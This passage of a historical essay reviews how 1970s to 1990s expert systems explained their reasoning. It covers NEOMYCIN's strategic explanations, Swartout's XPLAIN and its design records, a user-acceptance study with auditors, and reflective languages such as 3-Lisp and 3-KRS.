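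In the NEOMYCIN consultation, the patient is Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how long the headache has lasted, then how severe it is. The user types WHY. NEOMYCIN answers that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received and to develop the differential (the list of diagnoses still in contention), and that severity is a characterising feature of a headache. When the user types WHY again, it answers that the headache is a new finding, which it must characterise before using it in the diagnosis. After a third WHY, it gives the broader task of identifying the patient's main complaint.

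A physician learns from MYCIN's answer what the information is for and how much it will count. NEOMYCIN's answer explains why the question comes at that moment, but not what a severe headache would suggest. It also includes the fact that headaches vary in severity, which few physicians need to be told.

The next question shows the benefit more clearly. NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has a fever, and explains that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. This explanation includes both the strategy and the medical knowledge behind the question. Later it asks whether she has been in hospital recently, and explains that some general questions remain unasked and that it is looking into her medical history to complete the picture. MYCIN could not give a reason like that.

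The HOW command also changed. When a user asks how NEOMYCIN is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis, it lists what it has done, what it is doing and what it will do next. Pilots wanted similar information from their automation. But the list is repetitive, with four of its eight lines stating that the program gave, or will give, thorough consideration to any recent findings.

### Filling in the case and choosing what to mention

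Under the metarule behind the headache question, the program should, roughly, find out any information that would characterise the recent finding it is considering. If a user types ABSTRACT, NEOMYCIN prints the metarule as it stands: "a datum that can be requested is a characterizing feature of the recent finding". This states the strategy accurately but doesn't mention the headache or its severity. Because the metarule is general enough to serve every disease, it is nearly useless as an answer about this patient.

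NEOMYCIN recorded the particulars as it ran so that its explanations could include them. Each time it began a task, it stored the task's focus (the finding or hypothesis the task was about) and the metarule that had started the task. Each time a metarule succeeded, NEOMYCIN stored the values the metarule had used and any question that resulted. The explanation program then took the English template for the metarule and filled in its blanks from the record.

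By question 14, NEOMYCIN had used the same task to test five hypotheses. The record linked question 4, about fever, to infection and question 14, about an earlier biopsy, to tuberculosis, and it showed that a different metarule had prompted each question. So the program's explanations could state that fever is *strongly associated* with infection, but only that the biopsy result would make tuberculosis *more likely*.

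These answers are faithful in the same way as MYCIN's, because the program reports the metarule it ran and the values it used. But the conditions of the early metarules were Lisp code, with the English template stored alongside, so an explanation could be wrong if a programmer changed a condition and forgot to change the template.

Hasling and colleagues also found that the explanations failed wherever part of the strategy remained in ordinary code. They therefore rewrote two of MYCIN's basic functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. The program could then account for more of what it did, for instance by reporting that it was asking a question because it had failed to work out the answer from its rules. Most users would gain nothing from that detail, so choosing what to leave out became more important as the record became more complete.

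At first the program did not match the detail of its explanations to the user, and rules for doing so were still future work in 1983. Each WHY moved the explanation up one step, and the steps included every task and metarule. The program adjusted only its vocabulary. Users identified themselves at the start as experts in medicine or in the system, and a medical expert would read "is strongly associated with" where a programmer would read "triggers".

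The version that Clancey described in 1986 chose which tasks to mention by their focus. It skipped a task if the focus was a medical rule or a list of rules, since such tasks only carried out decisions already made. It mentioned a task if one of its metarules had set a new focus. Suppose the program is considering several diagnoses, narrows them to meningitis, and then picks a rule about seizures to test it. The explanation would mention the narrowing and the test, but leave out the steps for applying the rule.

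A change of focus is a better guide than the one in TEIRESIAS, which measured how informative a step was by the uncertainty of its rule. It marks a point where the program could have pursued something else, which is usually what someone asking "why this question?" wants to know about. But the method selects the same steps for every listener. Clancey called it a good heuristic but offered no test of it.

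NEOMYCIN's metarules had one of the same gaps as MYCIN's rules. The metarules for a task often had a fixed order, and the program had no record of the reasons for it. Clancey (1985), in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating A Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, traced these reasons to several sources, including the limits of human memory, the frequency of diseases and the cost of tests. In some places the order was arbitrary. NEOMYCIN could not have explained to a user why it put general questions where it did, just as MYCIN could not explain the alcoholic rule to the student who asked about it.

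### What the Stanford group tested

Clancey reported that NEOMYCIN's conclusions were "reasonably close" to MYCIN's on ten cases from an earlier evaluation of MYCIN. NEOMYCIN's task was also harder, because it started from complaints such as a headache and had to generate meningitis as a hypothesis, whereas MYCIN was told at the outset that the patient had meningitis.

There is much less evidence on NEOMYCIN's explanations. Clancey wrote in 1985 that no formal experiments had been completed, and that a prototype showed the program's terms to be "apparently close" to the expert's. One proposed test was whether the model could predict when a teacher would interrupt a student, and what the teacher would say. That would have needed more classroom cases in NEOMYCIN's area, or a program that covered more of medicine.

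Hasling and colleagues devote only one sentence to users, reporting that trials had shown people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. The paper does not say who took part or what they did. The finding is believable but awkward for a teaching program, because it suggests that strategic explanations are least useful to the people who know the least. Neither paper measures whether the explanations improved anyone's diagnoses.

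Clancey analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that it followed the procedure Beckett taught. This is somewhat encouraging because it shows that a person can learn to reason this way from a human teacher, but the evidence comes from only one student, who was also the best.

### What the strategy is a model of

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger introduced the program as a "psychological model for doing diagnosis". By 1985 Clancey described it more cautiously, as a model of one physician's competence, meaning what the physician could do when reasoning carefully. He compared its procedure to a grammar, which can account for a sentence even if the speaker never thought about the rules. Similarly, the program's tasks could account for a physician's questions, even though an experienced physician takes shortcuts and does not consciously go through each step.

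More than one path through the tasks could also account for the same question. A program that used NEOMYCIN's procedure to interpret students found three consistent explanations for a single question about fever. Some of the procedure did not come from the physician. Clancey was confident the procedure was complete mostly because of the mathematics of narrowing down a set of possibilities, which Beckett had never mentioned.

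So NEOMYCIN's explanations could be faithful to how the program worked but only plausible as accounts of how a physician thinks. Faithfulness to the program is enough for an operator who wants to know why it asked a question, but a student who takes the explanation as a description of expert thought is relying on the part that is only plausible.

In the 1970s, Clancey labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The builders had made a partial model of a medical practice rather than extracting and storing experts' knowledge, and students needed to know where the model came from, what it glossed over and when it would mislead them. Clancey had also come to see explanation as something two parties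 work out together, rather than something a program delivers to a user.

Clancey wrote that, with that view in 1975, an experiment with the original MYCIN in the medical school would have come before GUIDON. Students would have received the program and some cases showing what it could do, and their assignment would have been to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why.

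## XPLAIN and its successors: keeping a record of why the program was written as it was

NEOMYCIN could explain why it asked a question when it did, but Clancey had left out most of the medical reasons behind its rules. William Swartout, a doctoral student at MIT, was working on such reasons at about the same time. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he compared a program to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder, and a program can give good advice without any record of the reasons for its steps. Programmers need those reasons to write the code but leave them out of it because the computer can run it without them.

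### A true answer that explains nothing

Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had developed at MIT. Digitalis is a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. A poisonous dose is not much larger than a useful one.

One danger is that digitalis increases "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers working at once can set off ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also increases automaticity, so a patient with either needs less of the drug.

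The adviser checked for both conditions and could translate its code into English, much as MYCIN translated its rules. When it asked for the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was true but did not tell a physician what calcium had to do with digitalis. The code compared the calcium level with 10 and, if it was higher, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it contained nothing about automaticity.

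Other answers included unnecessary detail. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, the adviser reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from a second, set a reduction factor to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. The three list changes were record-keeping. Setting the reduction factor cut the dose by a third, but the explanation did not make this explicit.

Programmers could avoid such answers by attaching a prepared sentence to each part of the code, a method known as canned text. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, objected that a programmer can change the code without updating the sentence. The programmer also has to foresee every question.

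In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the adviser and put their questions to him aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure. Others asked for a justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose for a patient about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Others did not understand the program's questions, including one who wanted to know whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. The sessions were informal and Swartout did not formally analyse them. The adviser could answer only questions about its methods, and XPLAIN was an attempt to provide the justifications.

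### How XPLAIN wrote the adviser

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the adviser and record how it did so. The part of XPLAIN that did this, the Writer, was an automatic programmer, a program that turns a goal into working code. It finished writing the adviser before any physician used it. The Writer used two bodies of knowledge that people had to supply.

The *domain model* held medical facts as a network of causes. In this network, low potassium, high calcium and extra digitalis each increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. The model contained no instructions about what to do. Swartout compared it to what medical students learn in class in their first two years.

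The *domain principles* held the methods, which students pick up later by watching experienced practitioners. The principle for anticipating poisoning had three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale:** look for any finding that causes a dangerous change which more of the drug would also cause.
- **Prototype method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

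This principle does not mention potassium or digitalis. The words "drug", "finding" and "dangerous change" are blanks, which the Writer filled from the domain model. The adviser's check for low potassium came about as follows:

1. The Writer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and divided it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
2. It found the principle with a matching goal and put digitalis in the blank for the drug.
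3. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted the rationale. Low potassium fitted, because both it and digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation. High calcium fitted for the same reason.
4. It made a copy of the method for each finding. One copy became "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise, maintain it."
5. It treated the parts of each copy as new goals, such as finding out whether potassium is low, and continued until it reached built-in operations such as multiplication.

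The result was a tree, which Swartout called the refinement structure, with "administer digitalis" at the top and executable code at the bottom. XPLAIN kept this tree, along with the principle behind each step and the facts that had filled in the principle's blanks.

The two copies of the method did not specify what to do for a patient with both low potassium and high calcium. The Writer treated this as another goal, using a principle that made the reductions one after the other. The principle applied only if the two effects added up and neither finding caused the other. If one did cause the other, the adviser would cut the dose twice for one problem. The principle also required reducing the dose by multiplication, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, the adviser multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 for high calcium, which gives 0.20. If low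 potassium had the same multiplier, a patient with both would receive 0.16.

### From the record to an answer

When the new adviser asked for the potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN built its answer from the part of the tree that had produced the question:

| What the answer tells the physician | Where XPLAIN found it |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The goal above this step in the refinement structure |
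| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and more digitalis also increases automaticity | The domain rationale, filled in with facts from the domain model |
| If potassium is low, the system therefore reduces the dose | The prototype method, filled in for potassium |

The next question was about calcium. If the physician typed "why?" again, XPLAIN answered that high calcium also increases automaticity and compared it with potassium. This answer was shorter because XPLAIN kept track of which causal links it had already explained.

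Unlike canned text, these justifications are faithful, because the facts in the answer are the ones that led the Writer to include the potassium check. If someone deleted the link between potassium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, both the check and its justification would disappear. This holds only for code that the Writer produced. XPLAIN let programmers write some parts by hand, which it could translate into English but had no record of the reasons for.

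The record also had gaps. In Swartout's examples, the old adviser reduced the dose when calcium was above 10 and multiplied it by 0.75, while the new one used a threshold of 11 and a multiplier of 0.8. XPLAIN could explain why high calcium called for a smaller dose and print the formula with its constants, but its printed explanations give no reasons for the constants, such as why the dose should fall by a fifth. It also could not explain the tests it applied before combining two reductions, although Swartout acknowledged that whether two effects add up is a medical question that physicians might well ask.

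### Leaving out the computer's own steps

XPLAIN used labels to leave record-keeping steps out of its explanations. Whoever wrote a domain principle could mark a step in its method with a "viewpoint" to show that the step mattered only to people who maintained the program. The Writer copied the label whenever it copied the step, so no one had to go through the finished code line by line. The explanation program then left out any step whose label was on its list of exclusions.

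The same question could therefore have two answers. One sign of digitalis poisoning is a disturbance of heart rhythm called paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block. A physician who asked why the program required information about it would read that digitalis may cause it and that it is a highly specific sign of poisoning. With the exclusion removed, the answer was that the program would set an assessment to 1 if the sign was present and 0 if it was absent. A programmer might need that, but few physicians would. Swartout did not solve the problem of how to choose the viewpoint that suited a particular user.

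The domain principles also let XPLAIN explain its behavior at a level of abstraction that did not exist in the code. The old adviser described its check for sensitivities in seven lines, six of which only named a factor that it checked. Adding the code for each factor gave more detail but still did not show what the factors had in common. XPLAIN could state the principle that the system considers findings that cause a dangerous change which digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose if one is present. It then listed the findings, which were high calcium, low potassium and disease of the heart muscle. Whoever wrote the principle had in effect chosen the explanation's level of detail by deciding how general to make the principle.

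Swartout considered going further and letting the program tell "white lies", as teachers do when they simplify. One version of the adviser reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold. A later version reduced the dose more when potassium was lower. Swartout suggested keeping the old version and explaining it first, then describing what had changed. This might well have helped a beginner, but anyone who stopped reading after the first part would have an unfaithful explanation and would expect too large a reduction for a patient whose potassium was only slightly low.

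### What the record cost

At first Swartout planned to write the record by hand, because automatic programming seemed too hard. He changed his mind after finding that explaining a program well took much the same knowledge as writing it. Most of the difficulty lay in deciding how to represent the facts and principles, and getting the Writer to use them was then relatively easy. Swartout suspected that this was true in general and that there was no easier way to explain a program from an understanding of it, though one medical program is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

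He also considered the reverse approach, a system that would read existing code and work out the reasons behind it. Such a system would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and the same code might be consistent with more than one set of reasons.

Writing the reasons down also helped Swartout find a mistake in the old adviser, a benefit he had not planned. The old adviser treated myxedema as a condition that, like low potassium, made patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to express this in the new system, myxedema failed the test for effects that add up. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. It therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body clears the drug. The old adviser had accurately explained its steps for handling myxedema, but the steps themselves were wrong.

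Still, XPLAIN was far from replacing the old adviser. The Writer produced the code for anticipating and assessing toxicity, but not the routines for judging whether the drug was working, adjusting the dose in response, or modelling how the body clears it. Swartout expected that adding these would take a fair amount of programming but pose no major conceptual obstacles. The Writer also avoided some of the hardest parts of automatic programming, including choosing between different ways to implement a step and undoing choices that failed. The Writer's principles could in theory serve advisers on other drugs, which would have spread the work of writing them across several programs, but the 1983 paper describes no second adviser. It also reports no trial of the new explanations with physicians.

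XPLAIN also could not indicate how much the exact timing of a dose mattered, which could be what a physician most needed to know. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the adviser recommends waiting three hours before giving the next dose. A physician who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m., although a few hours make little difference with digitalis. Only a physician who already knew this could safely depart from the advice.

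### When the user does not understand the first answer

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California in the Explainable Expert Systems project, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Explanations in knowledge systems*, by Swartout, Paris and Moore, describes a framework that recorded justifications, general problem-solving strategies and the meanings of the system's terms. The definitions were meant to help answer questions like the one about "stable" kidneys, which XPLAIN had not tried to answer. *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, by Paris, treats producing explanations as a separate task from capturing the knowledge for them.

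One program built this way, the Program Enhancement Advisor, advised people on improving Lisp programs. The user chose whether to make a program more readable, easier to maintain or more efficient. The system then recommended changes, and the user could ask about each one.

Studies of real advisory conversations had shown that people often do not understand the first explanation and ask follow-up questions. XPLAIN could answer a second "why?" only by moving up a level in the tree. If the user asked a second "why?" after the question about tachycardia, XPLAIN answered that it was assessing digitalis toxicity, and that looking for highly specific signs was one step in doing so. This helped users who wanted to know the wider purpose, but not those who had not understood the first answer.

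*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that kept a record of the conversation as well as of the program's design. The system started from the goal of an explanation, then selected from several strategies for achieving it. It stored the goal, the plan it had used, and any assumptions it had made.

Suppose a digitalis adviser of this kind explains automaticity with a definition that assumes the user knows about the heart's natural pacemaker. If the user replies that the definition made no sense, the program can look up the definition's goal and assumptions, then explain the pacemaker or try an example instead of repeating the definition. The record also helps with a bare "why?", which might refer to the recommendation or to a claim in the last answer.

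Moore and Swartout illustrated the method with sample dialogues. The method addresses whether the user understands an explanation, which is a separate problem from whether the explanation is faithful. A program with a good record of the conversation but a poor record of its own design could rephrase its explanation several times and still give the wrong reason.

### Ye and Johnson's auditors

The case for this extra work depended on justifications being more useful to users than traces. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared justifications, traces and strategic explanations in a laboratory experiment with 20 practising auditors. The auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for diagnostic auditing tasks, and Ye and Johnson examined how each type of explanation changed the auditors' beliefs about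 the system's conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications were the most effective type.

Twenty people from one profession is a small sample for comparing three types of explanation. The expert system was simulated, so the result is evidence about the types of explanation, not about how well any program could produce them.

My main concern is that Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, and greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. They expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Users in those fields are also the least likely to notice when a convincing justification supports a wrong conclusion. Measuring acceptance covers only half of Southwick's standard, since it does not test whether users could refute the conclusion.

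Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* cites the experiment as evidence about non-expert users, although the participants were practising auditors. Later studies reviewed in the paper found that experts tend to prefer a trace once they have seen the conclusion, and use explanations to resolve disagreements and explore alternatives. Non-experts used justifications and definitions more. An experienced cardiologist, who learned about potassium years ago, might therefore get less from XPLAIN's account of it than a medical student would.

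### Use outside the laboratory

XPLAIN influenced other research programs, including ABEL, a system for disorders of the body's acids and salts. ABEL distinguished causes from associations and could explain itself at five levels of detail. Darlington also describes a European prototype, OPADE, that planned its explanations of drug prescriptions to suit doctors, nurses or patients.

There is little sign that these methods reached everyday use. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Díez (2004) found only isolated research on explanation, which was seldom applied in practice. They judged that most expert systems of the time explained themselves even less well than MYCIN had some thirty years earlier.

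Commercial shells had a practical reason to keep using the trace for explanations. Southwick points out that a shell had to work for any subject, and its makers had not designed it to capture the extra knowledge that better explanations needed. A customer would have had to supply a causal model and a set of principles for a program that already gave advice without them.

Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, reports that most commercial shells could describe their own rules only with canned text.

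## Reflective programs of the 1980s: systems with a working model of themselves

XPLAIN's design record was complete before the digitalis adviser was used with any patient, and running the adviser added nothing to it. Around the same time, other researchers wanted programs to keep a description of themselves while running and to act on it. Such a program could detect that it was stuck and change its method, repair a faulty rule, or report what it was doing. This work became known as computational reflection.

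*Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), an MIT doctoral thesis, lists the hopes people had for reflection. The main one was flexibility. An electronics program, for example, might choose its method according to whether the job was design, analysis or repair, and how much the circuit resembled ones it had handled before. Another hope was that systems would be easier to trust "if they could report on how they arrive at their decisions".

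The plan for building such programs extended a common view of AI, that a program reasons about the world by manipulating symbols that represent it. If so, a program should be able to reason about itself by manipulating symbols that represent its own operations. Smith doubted the premise but thought it worth pursuing.

Working programs already contained fragments of reflection. *Computational reflection*, a survey by Maes from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives an example from MYCIN. One rule concludes, with a certainty of 1.0, that no factors are interfering with a patient's bleeding if MYCIN has not established whether there are any. The rule is about MYCIN's own knowledge. It makes sense only after MYCIN has tried every other rule on the subject, and what Maes calls an "obscure piece of code" in the rule interpreter held it back until then. MYCIN's WHY command could print the rule but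 not that code.

### Causal connection

Maes defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself and is "causally connected" to itself, and explains the term with the example of a robot arm. The program that steers the arm stores the arm's position as numbers. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers change to match, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves to match.

A reflective system contains a description of itself. When the program changes, the description changes too, and when the program edits the description, its behaviour changes. The description is therefore always accurate about the aspects of the program it covers, whereas canned explanations can become inaccurate when the program changes.

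The simplest way to achieve causal connection is to run the program from its self-description, so that there is no second copy to update. Maes calls this *procedural reflection*. MYCIN's rules already worked much this way. The reflective languages extended the idea to the interpreter, which MYCIN could not read.

Reflection let programmers add a trace without altering the interpreter, as Davis had to do to record MYCIN's use of rules. Maes points out that in a reflective rule language, a programmer could add one rule that prints whichever rule has the highest priority, along with the data that match its conditions. Deleting the added rule would turn the trace off.

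The guarantee is limited because, as Maes notes, a self-description is never complete and a program always has a kernel it cannot expose and modify while continuing to run.

The guarantee also covers only the program as it is now, but an operator who asks "why did it do that?" is asking about a past decision. If the program has modified itself since then, an up-to-date self-description will not describe the program that made the decision. Smith made a related point with the example of falling out of a canoe. To work out what went wrong, you have to remember what you were doing just before you capsized, and working it out is useful only if you paddle differently afterwards.

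### FOL: a theory about a theory

Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, was a program for reasoning in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Weyhrauch's *Prolegomena* describes a "metatheory", which is a theory about another theory, and reflection principles, which are rules for carrying results between the two. For example, an ordinary theory might include the sentence "Socrates is human", and its metatheory might include the statement that this sentence is provable in the ordinary theory.

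Maes illustrates this kind of design with a small logic program. One theory holds Maes's own beliefs, including the rule that humans are mortal. A second holds the beliefs of someone called John: Socrates is Greek, and Greeks are human. A metatheory describes what follows from John's beliefs. If a user asks whether Socrates is mortal according to John, the program proceeds as follows:

1. John's theory has no rule about mortality, so its last clause passes the question up to the metatheory. The question is now whether "Socrates is mortal" is provable in John's theory.
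2. The metatheory lets a proof borrow rules from Maes's theory, on the assumption that other people reason by the same rules. It borrows "humans are mortal".
3. It now has to show that "Socrates is human" is provable in John's theory. This follows from John's own beliefs.
4. The metatheory records the result as a theorem, and the interpreter adds "Socrates is mortal" to John's theory.

The program has reasoned about reasoning, and the result has changed what it will do next. But if someone asks why John believes that Socrates is mortal, the program has no record that the belief came from the borrowed rule. The new fact in John's theory looks just like the facts that were there at the start, and the metatheory records only that it is a theorem. A programmer could add a step to store the proof, but reflection does not record reasons by itself.

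FOL kept its theories connected to the running program in two ways. "Semantic attachment" tied symbols in a theory to the Lisp procedures and data they stood for, which kept the description accurate. Reflection principles applied conclusions about a theory to the theory itself. Maes warns that proving that these two mechanisms keep the program and its description consistent is much harder than when there is only one copy. FOL also moved up to the metatheory only when the programmer told it to, so it could not do this on its own when it got stuck.

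### Doyle and Batali: reasons for beliefs and actions

Jon Doyle, at MIT, worked on systems that stored the reasons for each belief along with the belief. Smith notes that these reasons played a causal role in the systems' reasoning. Suppose a program assumes that a power supply works because nobody has reported a fault. When a report arrives, the reason no longer holds, and the program withdraws the belief and any others that depended on it.

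This suits explanation better than the logic program about John. The stored reason is what an operator would want to know, and it is faithful because the program would not hold the belief without it. *A Model for Deliberation, Action and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) extended the approach from beliefs to decisions about what to do.

John Batali, also at MIT, reviewed the work of Smith, Weyhrauch and Doyle and argued that an agent without introspection cannot represent some of the problems it must solve. For example, a robot may keep arriving late because it spends too long planning. If it can represent only the room around it, and not its own planning, it cannot represent the cause of the delay.

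Batali wanted an agent to run on a theory of how and why actions achieve goals, and to use the same theory as a description of itself. An explanation based on this description would be in terms of goals, which is the level an operator usually needs. But nobody had such a theory in a form that could run a program, so the idea remained a research aim.

### 3-Lisp: a program that can reach its interpreter

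In most programming languages, a program cannot refer to the interpreter that runs it. Smith's examples of what the program therefore cannot find out include how long it has been working on the current problem and what caused the interpreter to start the current procedure. The second is a version of the pilots' question "why did it do that?"

Smith's 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp, opened up the interpreter. A programmer could write a "reflective" function, which ran at the interpreter's level instead of the program's. The interpreter passed it three things:

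- the expression it had been about to process
- the *environment*, a list of the program's variables and their current values
- the *continuation*, which is what remained to be done with the result

Maes gives the example of a program that divides x by y, where x is 36. If y is 12, the answer is 3. If y has no value, an ordinary Lisp program stops with an error. In the reflective version, a function receives the name "y" before the interpreter has looked it up. The function searches the environment, finds no value, sets y to 1 and passes that value to the continuation. The division then gives 36.

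The function could report that y was missing, but as written it doesn't, so a user who sees 36 has no sign that anything was wrong. Maes describes this as a general danger of systems that handle their own errors, because the programmer or user no longer hears about them. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 caused the same kind of problem by correcting for a failing engine without reporting it.

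### An endless tower on a finite machine

The interpreter that a reflective function reaches is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it needs its own interpreter, also written in 3-Lisp. Smith defined the language as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, and so on.

des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explains how a finite machine can behave like this tower. Almost every level does the same monotonous work. The interpreter at level 2, for example, normally processes only the code of the interpreter at level 1, which is always the same. A level that processes nothing except this standard code is "boring". A program's *degree of introspection* is the number of the highest level that is not boring:

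- An ordinary program has degree 1. Level 1 processes the user's code, and every level above it is boring.
- The division program has degree 2. The user's reflective function runs at level 1, so level 2 has to process it.
- If that function called another reflective function, the second one would run at level 2, and the program would have degree 3.

A conventional interpreter, written in some other language, can run any program of degree 1. To run a program of degree n, the machine places n − 1 copies of the 3-Lisp interpreter between the program and the conventional interpreter. The division program needs one copy, and a program of degree 3 needs two.

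The degree is seldom known in advance. The machine could start with no copies and restart with one more whenever the program needed it. Des Rivières preferred to have the machine work out, mid-run, what state the extra copy would have been in and continue from there. Once the extra level became boring, the machine could drop it. Dropping it was the risky step, because the user's code might have left a "time bomb" at the higher level that would go off later.

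Each extra level slows the program, usually by orders of magnitude. If one level made it 10 times slower, a program of degree 3, which has two extra levels, would run 100 times slower. This slowdown is severe, but it affects only programs that use the upper levels, so speed alone does not explain why reflective programs did not become good at explaining themselves.

The extra levels also make a program harder to understand because, as Maes points out, what happens at one level depends on the code at the levels above it. To understand why the division program gave 36, a user needs an account of both the division and the function that supplied the 1. If a third level had changed that function, the user would need an account of that change too.

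### What 3-Lisp could report

Smith achieved the technical goal with 3-Lisp, a working language in which a program could inspect and change the process that was running it. 3-Lisp's self-description consisted of expressions, environments and continuations. According to des Rivières, it left out error handling, input and output, and memory management.

It also left out the reasons for its own design. In the preface to the thesis, Smith recalls that 3-Lisp was working within a few weeks of the decision to study this kind of reflection, but that explaining in English why it was designed that way took the rest of the year, about ten times as much work as the programming. Smith concluded that the principles that make a program coherent are often missing from its code. Davis had found the same problem with MYCIN's interpreter. Giving a program access to its interpreter does not solve this problem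 if the interpreter does not contain the reasons.

Smith had wanted more than 3-Lisp, and had spent most of the previous five years on a language called MANTIQ, in which descriptions of what was to happen would themselves make it happen. In a language like that, a user could tell a repair program to check capacitors first because they fail more often than resistors, and the program would follow the advice and be able to cite it. By 1986, Smith reserved the word "reflective" for systems that could also represent their relation to the world around them, such as whether their data described it accurately. Maes noted that nobody had yet built such a system.

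### 3-KRS: a meta-object for every object

In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, Maes brought reflection to object-oriented programming, in which a program is a collection of objects that hold data and procedures and send each other messages. Earlier object-oriented languages mixed facts about the world with facts about the program. For example, if an object represented a book, its "author" entry might mean the person who wrote the book or the programmer who created the object.

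In Maes's language, 3-KRS, each object held only facts about the thing it represented. A paired *meta-object* held the facts about the object as a piece of software, such as how it inherited information from other objects, how to print it, and how to make another like it.

In 3-KRS, messages are objects too, so each one has a meta-object with a procedure for evaluating it. To trace a particular message, a programmer temporarily replaces its meta-object with one that prints some information, evaluates the message in the old way, and prints again. The programmer doesn't have to edit the message, and restoring the old meta-object ends the trace.

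Meta-objects are also objects, so each must have a meta-object of its own. 3-KRS avoided this infinite regress by creating a meta-object only when something needed it. It also had a second interpreter, hidden from the programs, that handled all standard behaviour. If a meta-object specified non-standard behaviour, 3-KRS ran the meta-object's procedure instead.

This weakens the claim that a self-description cannot be wrong. For standard behaviour, 3-KRS ran a hidden interpreter instead of the code that a program could read, and the two matched only if Maes had written the interpreter correctly. 3-Lisp relied on the same kind of match at the top of its finite tower. Causal connection left fewer places where the description and the behaviour could differ, but the implementer still had to make them match in those places.

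3-KRS succeeded as a programming tool. Maes built a library of meta-objects for tracing, stepping through a program, and changing features of the language. But the system's self-description consisted of messages, instances and inheritance, because an object-oriented interpreter works with those. If a robot programmed in 3-KRS went round a crate, its meta-objects could accurately report the messages involved. They could explain the detour only if the programmer had also represented crates and routes as reasons for sending those messages.

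### Who chose the terms

A program can reason about itself only in the terms its designer has provided. Smith compared this to human self-knowledge, which also depends on some theory of oneself. Maes shows how much the choice matters with three descriptions of the same Lisp interpreter:

| Description | What the program can refer to | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A single call to the interpreter | The interpreter as a whole, the program, the environment and the continuation | How the interpreter works inside |
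| A list of cases | How the interpreter treats each kind of expression | The continuation |
| Machine operations | Registers and memory addresses, and so the use of time and space | The interpreter's recursive structure |

All three are accurate. The third would let a program work out why it was using so much memory, which the second would not. None would help an operator understand why the program had chosen one plan over another.

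In procedural reflection, a program's description of itself also has to run the program efficiently, so the designer is not free to choose the terms that explain best. Maes found that explaining well and running efficiently often conflict. This is good evidence that 3-Lisp and 3-KRS could not explain much to operators because their self-models were at the level of the code.

The alternative was *declarative reflection*, in which the self-description is a set of statements about the program, such as a limit on its running time. The interpreter has to find a way to satisfy them. Maes considered it an open question how far this could work.

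A simpler technique, the "frame", did give users something they could read. In a frame, a programmer attaches entries to each piece of knowledge that describe it. In Maes's example, the entries for John's age record that its value is 27, that its source is "computed", and that it depends on his birth year and the current year. A program can use these entries to answer the question "where did 27 come from?" in plain words. By the time of Maes's survey, almost all commercial expert-system shells included frames. Frames could answer such questions because someone had decided in advance what users might ask about.

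Explanation was also not the main goal of the reflective languages. Maes gives their primary purpose as making systems more flexible and robust, and the tracing examples are for programmers who want to follow their own code. Maes also acknowledges that reflection could make programs harder for everyone else to understand. A program that can modify itself may run different code from what its programmers wrote, so people can no longer rely on the original code to predict what it will do.

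### REFLECT: a model above the code

Around 1990, REFLECT, a European project coordinated from Amsterdam, tried to build self-models in terms closer to those of human experts. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it began from a list of things that human experts could do and expert systems could not, including judging the limits of their own competence, maintaining their knowledge and giving a "sensible explanation".

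The researchers deliberately based their self-models on something other than the code. A REFLECT system had two parts: an existing expert system that solved problems, and a second component that reasoned about the first using an abstract model of it. The model had three kinds of knowledge, which Southwick's car-repair program can illustrate:

- *Domain knowledge* holds facts about the subject, such as that a clogged filter keeps petrol from the engine.
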